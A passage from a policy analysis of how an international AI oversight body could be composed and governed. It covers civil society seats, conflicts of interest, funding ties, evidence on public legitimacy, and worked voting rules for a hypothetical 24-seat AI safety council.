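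The finding about affected people is the most likely to carry over to AI. International NGOs, which are mostly in Europe and North America, have staff, language skills and travel money that a data labeller in Nairobi or a benefits claimant cut off by an algorithm lacks. If a charter asks "civil society" to nominate people, the well-resourced groups will fill the seats. Reserving some seats for organisations whose own members are affected by AI would help. The Global Fund does this with its seat for communities affected by the diseases it targets.

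Pay matters here as well. The UN panel's seats are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Morse and colleagues expected their working groups to meet every two weeks and thought the workload might drive some experts out. A company can treat this service as part of an employee's job, but a small NGO loses a worker for that time. KFF's interviewees complained of unpaid seats and no staff, a disadvantage that grows as the papers become more technical.

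### Money behind the members

Company money reaches AI governance research through ordinary grants and donations. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for a Montreal centre that supports the Global Partnership on AI, includes advice for NGOs. Google's charitable arm paid for it, and two of the ten members of its advisory group worked for Microsoft. Its authors declare no conflicts of interest. The report discloses the funding, and the grant doesn't show that Google shaped the findings. But if one of its authors sought a civil society seat, the charter would have to specify whether a grant like this counts as a tie. CDT, whose European office supplies the Forum's non-commercial co-chair, has also long accepted donations from technology companies, and it publishes its donors.

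AI safety research depends on a few donors, some of whom have invested in AI companies. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has been the field's largest philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Both Open Philanthropy and Tallinn helped fund LawZero, the non-profit that the UN panel's other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, launched in 2025.

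In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported close links between the UN panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. Such links don't prove that anyone softened a finding. Bengio is among the best-known critics of the race to build more powerful AI, so a donor's investments don't reliably predict what a grantee will say. Dependence is probably the greater danger, because a group that gets most of its budget from one donor will hesitate to criticise a company the donor cares about, even if the donor never asks it to hold back.

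Two months earlier, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel named its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on a technology fortune. The panel's report also left out individual members' declarations of interest. The UN General Assembly had required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and, if appointed, throughout their terms, but its resolution doesn't provide for public access to the disclosures.

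Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. They also disclosed that Dignum had sat on the UN body that first recommended the panel. The field is small enough that even the panel's critics share its funders, and the website that published their work disclosed its own grants from the Omidyar Network.

### How much do ties change a vote?

The best evidence on how financial ties affect votes comes from drug regulation. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied votes by members of FDA advisory committees between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with about 52% for members without ties. Members with ties to both that company and its competitors showed no such bias.

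An 11-point gap can matter in a close vote. On an 11-member committee where each member has a 52% chance of voting "yes", a drug wins a majority 55% of the time. If three of the members have exclusive ties and a 63% chance of voting "yes", the drug wins 63% of the time. This assumes that members vote independently, and the effect could be larger if they persuade each other. The study can't fully separate the effect of payment from that of belief, since companies tend to hire people who already like their products.

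For an AI body, the result suggests that a stake in one developer is more dangerous than money from several. An expert who owns shares in a single private company, consults for one laboratory or has a grant from one company's foundation should be barred from voting on that company's models. The bar should also cover competitors' models, because the company would gain from a strict ruling on them. A pension fund with shares in every large technology company is a much smaller worry.

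### Rules that might help

**Disclosure** of interests is the minimum requirement. Tucker and colleagues compare three versions: the European Medicines Agency publishes members' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them. They recommend the most open version, along with a standing committee that can order recusals. They are right that publication alone is not enough, because members who declare a conflict can still vote. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* adds that an allegation of bias can undermine a competent panel's report even when its members are honest.

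Recusals can make a motion harder to pass. If a 20-member board requires two thirds of all its seats, or 14 votes, and three members recuse themselves, a motion needs 14 of the remaining 17 votes, or 82%. Each recusal then has the same effect as a "no" vote, so members with conflicts still influence the result. If the rule counts only members present and voting, the motion needs 12 of 17. The charter should count only those members, and should let a constituency replace a recused member with an alternate who has no conflict.

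**Cooling-off periods** are harder to set. A long ban on former company staff would exclude many of the people who understand advanced models best, including some of the sharpest critics. Euronews (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, had warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril", and that Zoë Hitzig, who had left OpenAI, had deep reservations about its strategy. Morse and colleagues would admit such people without a cooling-off period.

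A former employee's independence depends more on what they still owe or own than on how long ago they left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. An expert still bound by such an agreement is not independent, while one who has sold their shares and signed nothing may be independent within a few months. The rule for members leaving the body should be stricter than the rule for those joining, because a member who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to please it while still voting. A ban of a year or two on working for any company the member has ruled on seems reasonable, and the body should pay the member for part of that time if it wants people without savings to apply.

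**Pooled funding** means that donors pay into a common budget and can't attach money to a particular report. Tucker and colleagues recommend it for the UN panel, whose founding resolution invites private companies as well as states and foundations to contribute. Pooling doesn't hide useful information as long as the body publishes each contribution, but the body can still depend on one donor. If a donor that provides half the pool leaves, half the programme would close. A cap on any donor's share, perhaps 15%, and commitments paid several years ahead would do more to reduce this dependence. So would a compulsory fee on developers, like the Accord's charge to clothing brands, because a company can't withdraw it in protest.

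Rotation keeps members from becoming too close to the companies they oversee, but it causes problems when all terms end together or terms are very short. All 40 of the UN panel's terms end on 11 February 2029, so the panel could lose all its experienced members at once, and governments could reshape it in a single vote. Replacing a third of the members each year avoids both problems. Very short terms are a mistake because they put more people on the job market at any given time and give an advantage to company lobbyists with a decade of experience.

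Recall should apply only to representatives. A constituency could remove its member by a two-thirds vote of its organisations, a threshold high enough to stop one large funder from arranging a removal through a few grantees. Experts should lose their seats only for misconduct, such as hiding a conflict of interest, and a committee that the board doesn't control should decide these cases.

### Signs of capture

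Comparing the votes of members with and without ties is the most direct check, but it is slow. To detect a gap as large as the one Pham-Kanter found, a body would need roughly 310 votes from each group. If three members with ties each vote on 20 models a year, collecting that many votes from them takes about five years. The body should publish each member's votes anyway, because journalists and researchers can combine them with votes from other bodies.

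Earlier signs usually appear in what the body does not discuss. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the UN panel's first report gave more space to catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining why, and that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not doubt anyone's integrity. They also pointed out that the panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, then relied heavily on evidence from developers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presents "a broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point, so a reader can't tell who disagreed about what, or whether members simply agreed or were under pressure from industry.

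Other signs are easier to count: how often members recuse themselves, how many later take jobs with developers, how long proposals that would cost companies money wait for a vote, and which groups resign. Resignations are the most ambiguous, because when critics leave, the body also loses the votes that would have exposed the problem. This may have happened in the Forest Stewardship Council's environmental chamber. Someone should ask departing members why they left and publish the answers.

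## Whether civil society seats make a body more accepted

Even a carefully chosen board needs governments, developers and the public to accept its rulings. Supporters of civil society seats often argue that the seats help by making a body more legitimate. Legitimacy can mean a moral right to rule, which a body has if it meets principles such as justice and democracy, or people's belief that the body uses its authority properly. A regulator that approved everything companies sent it, for example, might be popular without having any right to rule.

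Surveys can't settle the complaint that nobody elected the NGOs, because it concerns the moral standard. They can show what people believe, and researchers have run several experiments to test whether civil society participation changes those beliefs.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to groups that read about the same body with one detail changed, such as whether NGOs take part. Respondents then rate their confidence in the body, often on a scale from 0 to 10. If the group told that NGOs take part averages 5.4 and the other averages 5.0, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, NGO participation raised confidence by 0.4 points.

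Such experiments measure people's opinions of a body, not whether they would obey it. Someone who approves of an AI body in an experiment may still be angry when it withdraws a chatbot they use every day.

### Climate delegations with and without NGOs

Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer of ETH Zurich ran the experiments closest to the question. They recruited an international sample through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks, and asked about national delegations to the UN climate talks. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) summarises three experiments.

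In the first experiment, participants filled a five-person delegation from a pool of government agencies and civil society organisations. Most chose two or three from each. Some had first read that negotiations should be transparent and representative, and others that they should be effective, but this made no difference to their choices. People evidently like the idea of civil society taking part, though perhaps not for the reasons its advocates usually give.

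In the second experiment, one group saw a delegation of only officials, and the other saw one that also had members from an environmental NGO, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for transparency, representation and expected effectiveness. Respondents somewhat distrusted the business representative but rated the NGO, the scientists and the officials about equally.

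In the third experiment, participants rated the talks with a mixed delegation, then rated them again after learning that only officials would attend from the next year. Gampfer writes that their ratings fell "dramatically" on all three measures, though his summary doesn't give the size of the fall. Another group went from an all-government delegation to a mixed one, and its ratings rose substantially. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the EU's account of the wider project, also concludes from experiments in India, the United States and China that civil society participation did not raise legitimacy as a fixed condition, but that changing existing practice had a large effect.

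The second experiment gave respondents nothing to compare their delegation with, which may be why it found so little. The third made the comparison obvious, so some participants may have guessed what reaction the researchers were looking for. Members of the public rarely see such a comparison, and few people outside the field probably noticed when the Global Partnership on AI dropped its civil society vote in 2024.

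Bernauer, Gampfer and colleagues (2017) surveyed 932 people in China for *Could More Civil Society Involvement Increase Public Support for Climate Policy-Making?* Including civil society in the policy-making process improved ratings of transparency by 14% and of representation by 24%. Respondents again did not welcome business groups. Few Chinese civil society organisations are independent of the government, so respondents gave credit for participation by groups that might have had little freedom to disagree.

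A partial replication in Germany was more favourable to civil society. *Civil Society and Global Environmental Governance* (Read, 2022), a master's thesis at Leiden University, found that including civil society raised support, mainly because respondents expected better results from the talks. It is weaker evidence than the original work because it is a student project that relied partly on a convenience sample, but it suggests that people may value NGOs as much for their expertise as for whom they represent.

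The climate experiments suggest that founders of an AI body may get little public credit for including civil society from the start, while removing it later could damage the body's public standing. This pattern would also give founders an undesirable incentive to start without civil society and get credit for adding it later. None of the three delegation experiments tested a vote for NGOs at the talks. The NGO members joined a team that spoke for their government, which is closer to consultation.

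### What else raises confidence

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) ran a larger and more representative experiment in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Respondents answered questions about the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. One group stated its confidence in each. The other six groups, of about 820 people each, first read a sentence attributing one good quality to the organisation.

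| Quality that respondents read about | Rise in confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Meetings held in public | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| An equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

None of the six sentences mentioned civil society, so the 0.425 for public meetings does not measure the effect of giving NGOs seats. The effects are also modest. The largest is about the size of the gap between respondents' confidence in the UN Security Council and in the IMF.

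Efficient decision-making raised confidence about as much as public meetings did. If a civil society veto made a body visibly slower, the lost confidence could therefore cancel whatever the seats had gained, though this is an inference, because Dellmuth and colleagues tested each quality separately. Vikberg's *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations* offers some indirect support. Non-state participation improved policy-making when it was active and modest in scale, but had no effect or a harmful one when it was passive or extensive. This favours having a few active members over many observers.

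Five of the six sentences raised confidence in the IMF and two raised confidence in the UN's security work, but none had a statistically significant effect on confidence in the climate talks. This may be because people hold powerful organisations to more standards, and the IMF has more authority than the climate talks. It may also be because people know less about the IMF, so a new fact changes their minds more easily. An AI body that could take products off the market would be both powerful and unfamiliar, so its design would probably matter more to the public than the design of the climate talks does.

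Sample size may also explain why no effect appeared for climate. If answers typically fall about 2.5 points from the average, comparing two groups of 820 can reliably detect a difference of about 0.35 points on a single question, but could easily miss a smaller one.

Giving a body more power need not make it less popular. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) tested this with survey respondents in Germany and the United States. According to the abstract of their paper, *Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?*, people's views depend on the perceived quality of a body's procedures and results rather than on how much authority it has. A body could therefore issue binding rulings on AI models without losing public support, provided people thought it worked well.

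### Ratings of existing organisations

*Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) used a survey to compare 49 real international organisations. Respondents saw organisations as more legitimate if they gave non-state actors access to decision-making. This is the most direct evidence in favour of civil society access, but the study was not an experiment, and organisations that admit NGOs may differ in other ways, such as having more democratic members. "Access" can also mean anything from a speaking slot to a vote.

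Most of the features that raised perceived legitimacy did not raise perceived effectiveness. Organisations with autonomous secretariats were rated better at solving problems, whereas in the study of 30 organisations described earlier, giving authority to independent bodies was associated with fewer decisions. An organisation can solve more problems with fewer decisions, but raters may also be giving it credit for looking professional.

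Leaders seem to trust traditional organisations run by governments slightly more than newer arrangements. In *Legitimacy and Modes of Global Governance* (2021), Jonas Tallberg analysed interviews with 860 leaders in politics, the civil service, business, the media, research and civil society. Some came from Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States, and others worked at the global level. They rated eight traditional organisations and four newer ones: ICANN, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), the Kimberley Process and the G20. The World Health Organization scored highest by some margin. The traditional organisations scored higher on average in every country except Russia, where the two types tied.

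ICANN and the FSC, the two bodies in which non-state members hold the power, ranked in the middle among elites, level with the World Bank and ahead of the IMF and the Security Council. The G20 and the Kimberley Process, neither of which gives civil society a vote, pulled down the average, so the low average doesn't show that sharing power with non-state groups makes elites respect a body less.

### What people want from an AI body

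Recent surveys on AI leave open whether civil society seats make a body more accepted. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment from December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents judged hypothetical regulations that varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether the regulators were public authorities or companies, and whether the rules were national or international. People generally preferred safety, public authorities and international rules. The experiment did not vary who sat on the regulator's board.

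An earlier survey of American voters and AI experts, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), seems more encouraging for NGOs. The most popular choice in both groups for managing the risks of advanced AI was "international treaties, intergovernmental organizations, and NGOs", ahead of companies or national governments. But that option combines three different things, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted NGOs in particular.

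Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. *Lost in Translation* (2025) cites a University of Toronto survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries. When asked who should regulate AI, respondents preferred the companies that develop it, but only 21% said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

Apparently no published experiment separates the effect of a civil society vote from that of a consultation, for AI or anything else. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Each respondent could read about an AI body whose board has no civil society members, some who advise, or some who vote. Under the same assumption about how widely answers vary, detecting a gap of 0.2 points between any two versions would take about 2,450 people per version, or 7,350 in all. The researchers should then describe a ruling that respondents dislike, such as the withdrawal of a popular model,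 and ask whether they would accept it.

Until someone does this, there is no basis for claiming that voting seats increase public acceptance more than advisory seats do, so the case for a vote has to rest on how it affects decisions.

### Seats without influence

Dellmuth and Tallberg, who extended the earlier work to seven organisations, found that citizens' views of an organisation move in line with the information they are given about its procedures and performance. That is reassuring if the information is accurate. But it also means that announcing civil society seats could raise confidence in a body even if the seats carry no power, and there is a hint of this in the Chinese experiment.

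The response to Covid-19 shows that civil society can take part in an international body and still have little power. In April 2020 the World Health Organization and its partners launched the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator, a partnership to develop and share tests, treatments and vaccines. Civil society representatives joined its working groups after governments, foundations and health agencies had settled the main design. Many of them argued for sharing vaccine technology and distributing doses more fairly, but they had no power over rich governments that were buying directly from manufacturers. The partnership's vaccine arm, COVAX, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered fewer than half.

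Similar problems exist in permanent institutions. In *Legitimacy in 21st-Century Polylateralism*, Lambin, Yeates and colleagues (2025) used documents and 15 interviews with officials and experts to assess Gavi, the Global Fund and the Global Financing Facility, which supports the health of women and children. They compared the funds with principles that donors and developing countries agreed on in Paris in 2005 and Busan in 2011. All three did fairly well on expertise and results but fell short on democracy and fairness.

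The clearest example is the Global Financing Facility, whose governing group of 32 includes two seats for civil society organisations and one for young people, all without a vote. Among the countries it helps, only those that contribute money through it can vote, and the rest advise. Gavi's single civil society member speaks for more than 4,000 organisations. Someone at the Global Fund told Lambin and colleagues that people still believed the fund involved communities just to "tick a box", and thought this was a mistake because programmes fail when they ignore the people they serve.

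Lambin and colleagues criticize the Global Fund's voting rule too harshly. They object that its two voting groups let donors block what poorer countries want, but poorer countries can block donors in the same way. The imbalance is that donors can also reduce their contributions. Lambin and colleagues use legitimacy as a moral standard, so their assessment can't show whether patients or citizens think less of the funds. A fund that failed every test could still be popular because it pays for medicine.

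Consultations on AI have had the same weakness. *Lost in Translation* compares how the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted citizens on AI, and concludes in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening".

The evidence that token participation increases approval is indirect. Experiments show that people approve more of bodies that include civil society, even without knowing what it achieved, and case studies show that it sometimes achieved little. No study has followed one body long enough to see whether people withdraw their approval when they learn this. Campaigners who left the Kimberley Process and the FSC withdrew theirs, and they were better informed than most people.

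### Whose acceptance matters

An AI body would need acceptance from several audiences that want different things. International organisations already choose whose acceptance to seek, and *Whose legitimacy beliefs count?* examines this practice at the World Health Organization, the International Criminal Court and the FSC.

Acceptance by states comes first, because without them the body would have no legal authority and probably no money. Washington and Beijing are harder to win over than the public in general. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the two countries, in which people trusted their own government most and the rival government least. This seems at odds with the preference for international rules across the seven countries. The most likely explanation is that people favour cooperation in principle but become warier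 when they picture the other country taking part.

A civil society seat might help here if its holder could reassure both publics. It could just as easily hurt, since many Chinese respondents would see an American NGO as an extension of the rival country, and many American respondents would see a Chinese NGO the same way. Each country's public would probably care where the seat holders came from before it cared whether they could vote.

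Giving the large powers more votes may not win over their leaders either. Tallberg and Verhaegen compared how elites in six countries view eight international institutions, and found only limited support for a link between a state's formal voice in an institution and how legitimate its elites consider it. Governments may still insist on votes because they want control.

Developers' approval matters too, at least until a law requires testing before sale, but no survey has asked them about civil society votes. In Tallberg's interviews, business leaders and civil servants most favoured traditional state-run organisations over newer ones, while people in the media and civil society favoured them least. If the same holds for AI, a civil society vote would please those who already support it but worry the officials and executives whose cooperation the body needs first.

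A board that gave developers votes to secure their cooperation would probably lose some public confidence, and adding NGOs might not restore it. Respondents in the climate experiments disliked business representatives, and few people trust technology companies to regulate themselves.

The conflict would be sharpest over the pace of releases. In the 2024 American survey, voters were more likely than AI experts to want development to slow down rather than continue or speed up. Civil society members who voted as the public wished would hold back some models that most experts were content to release. Developers could then plausibly argue that the board was ignoring the evidence, and the body would need governments willing to enforce the ruling anyway.

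## A worked set of voting rules for an AI safety body

This example uses an AI safety council with 24 seats: 12 for states, four for AI developers, four for civil society members and four for safety experts. Nobody has proposed such a council, and the group sizes are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Constituencies elect the civil society members, and the experts sit in a personal capacity.

Suppose that an advanced model stays off the open market until the council approves its release. Three rules for that vote are worth comparing:

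- **Rule A** requires 13 of all 24 votes, a simple majority.
- **Rule B** requires 16 of all 24 votes, which is two thirds.
- **Rule C** requires 7 of the 12 states and also 5 of the 8 civil society members and experts, who vote as one group. Developers can speak but not vote.

### Who can stop a release

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest "no" votes that can stop a release | 12 | 9 | 4 of the eight, or 6 states |
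| If all eight civil society members and experts vote "no" | Passes with 13 of the other 16 votes | Passes only if all 16 others agree | Fails |
| Allies the four civil society members need to block | 8 | 5 | None |
| Motions passed under random voting | 41.9% | 7.6% | 14.1% |

If all eight oppose a release, the 12 states and one developer can still approve it under rule A. Under rule B the states need all four developers, and any government that doesn't vote for the release blocks it. Under rule C the states can't approve it at all.

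The eight will seldom all agree, but under rule C four "no" votes are enough to block a release, because they leave only four possible "yes" votes, one short of the five needed. The four "no" votes can come from any mix of the two groups, so the civil society members, with only a sixth of the seats, could stop a release that every state and every expert supports.

The last row gives the council's power to act if every member tosses a coin. Twenty-four members can vote in 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 ways.

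- Under rule A, 2,704,156 of these combinations are 12–12 ties, or 16.1%. The other 83.9% divide evenly between approval and refusal, so 41.9% pass.
- Under rule B, 1,271,626 combinations have at least 16 "yes" votes, which is 7.6%.
- Under rule C, the states reach seven votes in 1,586 of 4,096 combinations (38.7%), and the eight reach five votes in 93 of 256 (36.3%). Both happen 14.1% of the time (0.387 × 0.363).

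Rule C therefore gives the eight a stronger veto than rule B does and blocks fewer motions. It requires only one vote more than an even split in each of its two groups, while rule B requires four more than an even split of the council.

The Council of the European Union, where governments vote on EU laws, usually needs the votes of 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) puts the Council's power to act at 13.2%, almost the same as rule C's. The Council nonetheless adopts hundreds of decisions a year.

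### When members don't toss coins

Petróczy and Csató think EU governments' preferences are similar rather than independent, so one country's support for a bill makes other countries' support more likely. In their alternative model, every member has the same chance of supporting a given motion, but that chance varies between motions. Some releases appeal to nearly everyone, and others to almost nobody.

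The table applies the idea to the 24-seat council. The last row assumes that every level of support from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

| Chance that each member supports the release | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.9% | 7.6% | 14.1% |
| 60% | 78.7% | 32.8% | 39.5% |
| 70% | 96.9% | 72.5% | 71.1% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| Any level, all equally likely | 48.0% | 36.0% | 37.0% |

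Rule C passes more disputed releases than rule B. It passes slightly fewer popular ones, because four members can easily end up opposed by chance even when support is high. Overall, the two rules are about equally likely to approve a release. The claim that rule C "blocks fewer motions" therefore depends on the coin-toss assumption.

Bloc voting gives a better reason to choose it. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends the random-vote model to teams whose members coordinate. If the 12 states always vote together and everyone else votes yes or no with equal probability, rule B passes 46.3% of releases and rule C passes 18.2%. Under rule B the states need only four more votes, which the four developers can supply.

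The developers' votes matter even when the states are divided. If all four developers vote for a release and the other 20 members vote by coin toss, rule A passes 74.8% of motions and rule B passes 25.2%. If all four vote against a competitor's model, rule A passes 13.2% and rule B passes 0.6%. Rule C passes 14.1% in both cases. Companies with money at stake probably wouldn't vote at random, so keeping these four out of release votes protects small developers from large ones and the public from all developers.

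### A rule for each kind of decision

Release approvals are one of the five kinds of decision an AI body makes, and the others need different rules.

| Decision | Rule | If the vote fails | Power of experts and civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting evaluation standards | 17 of all 24 votes | The old standard stays, but experts may update its tests | Both groups vote, and the eight can block together |
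| Judging whether an evaluation was adequate | 3 of the 4 experts | Evaluators repeat the test | Experts decide, and any two civil society members can demand written reasons |
| Approving a release | Rule C | The model stays off the open market. If the council hasn't voted within 30 days, vetted customers may use it | Both groups vote, and any four of the eight can block |
| Suspending a system in an emergency | Any 2 experts can start a seven-day hold. Extending it takes a majority of the non-developer members present | The hold ends | Experts start the hold. Civil society votes on extensions and can request a hold, which experts must answer within a day |
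| Passing budgets and rule changes | Budgets need 7 of the 12 states. Rule changes need 8 states, 3 experts and 3 civil society members | Last year's budget continues, and the charter stays as it is | Both groups advise on budgets, and any two members of either group can block a rule change |

Developers vote only on standards, because they know a great deal about them and no single product is at stake. The threshold of 17 is one vote above two thirds. With a threshold of 16, the states and developers could pass a weak standard over the objections of all eight experts and civil society members. The extra vote also makes standards harder to pass. If each member independently has an 80% chance of supporting a new standard, it passes 91.1% of the time instead of 96.4%.

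Rule C is too lenient for publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall them once they are public. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a possible US government project to build AI with human-level general abilities, suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for potentially irreversible ones. To publish weights, the council could require votes from 8 of the 12 states and 6 of the eight. At 80% support, this motion would pass 73.9% of the time, compared with 92.5% for an ordinary release.

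The emergency hold is adapted from the same proposal, in which any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated colleague who carries out the order. The staff member might then have to justify the halt to the project's risk teams within the hour, and the board would have the final say on a longer pause. The proposal cites Toyota, where anyone on the production line can stop it by pulling a cord. Somebody could abuse this power to sabotage the project, a risk the proposal acknowledges and aims to reduce by requiring senior approval for longer pauses.

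A council that oversees many companies has more to lose from false alarms, so requiring two experts seems safer than requiring one. Suppose each expert has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless incident for a dangerous one and a 70% chance of recognising a real danger.

| Experts needed to start a hold | Harmless incidents that trigger a hold | Real dangers that trigger a hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 34.4% | 99.2% |
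| 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 91.6% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.4% | 65.2% |

These figures assume that the experts judge independently. But they would be reading the same incident reports, so a second opinion would filter out fewer mistakes than the table shows. The choice to require two experts also depends on how bad a missed danger would be compared with a needless week off the market. A council much more worried about missed dangers could reasonably require only one.

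If all 20 non-developer members attend, an extension needs 11 votes, so the two experts who started the hold must persuade nine others within a week. Scher and colleagues propose a thirty-day rule for urgent changes, under which either the United States or China could end a change by withholding approval. In the 24-seat council, no single state could end a hold. The council could renew a hold four times before it had to take a full vote on the evidence.

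### Stress-testing rule C

Suppose a developer wins over two civil society members, who now vote for every release. A release needs five votes from the eight, so it now needs only three from the other six. Under random voting, the chance that the eight approve a release rises from 36.3% to 65.6%, and the council's approval rate rises from 14.1% to 25.4%.

Rule B is no more robust to capture, since two captured seats would raise its approval rate from 7.6% to 14.3%. Under rule C, the four experts can still block a release by themselves if only some civil society members are captured. Capture of all four civil society members is much worse, because a release then needs only one expert's vote.

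The charter could reduce this danger by requiring the five votes to include at least two from each group. That would lower the approval rate under random voting only slightly, from 14.1% to 12.9%, but three civil society members could then block a release on their own, instead of four. This seems acceptable as long as it is hard to capture seats in order to block releases. If a company captured two seats and used them to vote against a competitor's release, the release would need five of the other six votes, and the approval rate would fall to 4.2%.

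**Experts who split evenly.** If two experts support a release and two oppose it, the release needs three of the four civil society members. The number they must supply depends on the experts:

| Experts in favour | Civil society votes needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0 | The release fails |

The civil society members therefore have the most say when the experts disagree. That is reasonable if the experts accept the same test results and differ over how much risk to tolerate, but not if they disagree about whether the test worked, which the civil society members are least able to judge. The adequacy vote should therefore come first. Three of the four experts must accept the evaluation before the council votes on the release, and a two–two split means another test.

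If three of the twelve states walk out, the number of votes needed depends on the charter's wording. If it says "seven of the twelve states", the remaining nine must still supply seven votes, so three of them can block. If it says "more than half of the states present", five votes are enough. Under random voting, the council's approval rate falls to 3.3% in the first case and rises to 18.2% in the second. A third wording, "seven twelfths of those present", would require six votes, because seven twelfths of nine is 5.25, which rounds up to six.

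If all the seats count, an absence, like a recusal, has the effect of a "no" vote, so states that dislike a release can block it by leaving. If only those present count, a quorum of seven states would let four approve a release on behalf of twelve. A sensible compromise is to count only those present but require at least eight states to attend and at least five to vote "yes".

A member's departure can also shift power among those who stay. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) found that Britain's exit from the EU reduced the power of the seven smallest remaining countries, because the EU's voting rule counts both countries and population. The 24-seat council is simpler, since each state has one vote. If it weighted states' votes by population or computing power, it would need to calculate the effect of each country's possible departure.

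No formula accounts for which three states leave. If the United States and China were among them, the remaining members could still approve or refuse releases, but they would have little authority over most of the companies that build the models.

### What a state would object to

*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States would press other G20 countries not to establish new AI oversight bodies. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (*‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). However, Germany and Canada were among twenty countries that called for a global oversight body in September, while the United States abstained (*Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, Hallas, 2026). China does not oppose international oversight within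 the UN framework, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026).

Even if American policy changed, a large state would dislike having one vote in twelve. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how countries could agree on rules for AI chips, warns that states could collude against any major power that cannot block new rules by itself. It predicts that such powers would negotiate for a veto in practice. It also says that some people would welcome a supermajority's power over a single state as a check on concentrated power.

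Under rule C, a state would need six of the 12 state votes to block a release alone. Giving the United States and China six each would leave none for anyone else, so a veto for both would have to be a separate clause. If a release needed the support of at least seven states, including both countries, the approval rate under random voting would fall from 14.1% to 5.7%.

The veto would also be less useful than it sounds. Unapproved models stay off the open market by default, so an American veto could block a Chinese model but could not get an American one approved. For that, a government with a leading developer needs votes in favour, and under rule C it must win the support of six other states and five of the eight. A veto over extending emergency holds would protect its companies better, and it would probably ask for that next.

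Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) shows how much further than rule C a design might go to satisfy Washington. It proposes a joint project to build advanced AI, not a regulator. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Decisions on deployment would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the nine founding members, so any four founders could block a deployment. If votes followed the planned shares, the other eight founders would have 15% between them, and the United States could just reach two thirds of the votes with the support of all eight. Companies could buy shares but not vote, and civil society would have no seat.

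### What a developer would object to

Developers disagree about whether anyone should be able to block a release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five companies. Anthropic accepts a government agency with the power to block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Google prefers that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. OpenAI wants a central government testing body but doesn't address whether it should be able to halt a release. Microsoft proposed licensing in 2023. Meta rejects review before release and argues that a delay of even a month could make the United States lose its lead.

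On that reasoning, Meta would find the 30-day deadline unacceptable, although the delay would be shorter if the council reviewed a model while its developer was still testing it. Other companies would object more to losing their votes than to the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Companies that expect to help run their own regulator would be dissatisfied with four of the 24 votes on standards and none on releases.

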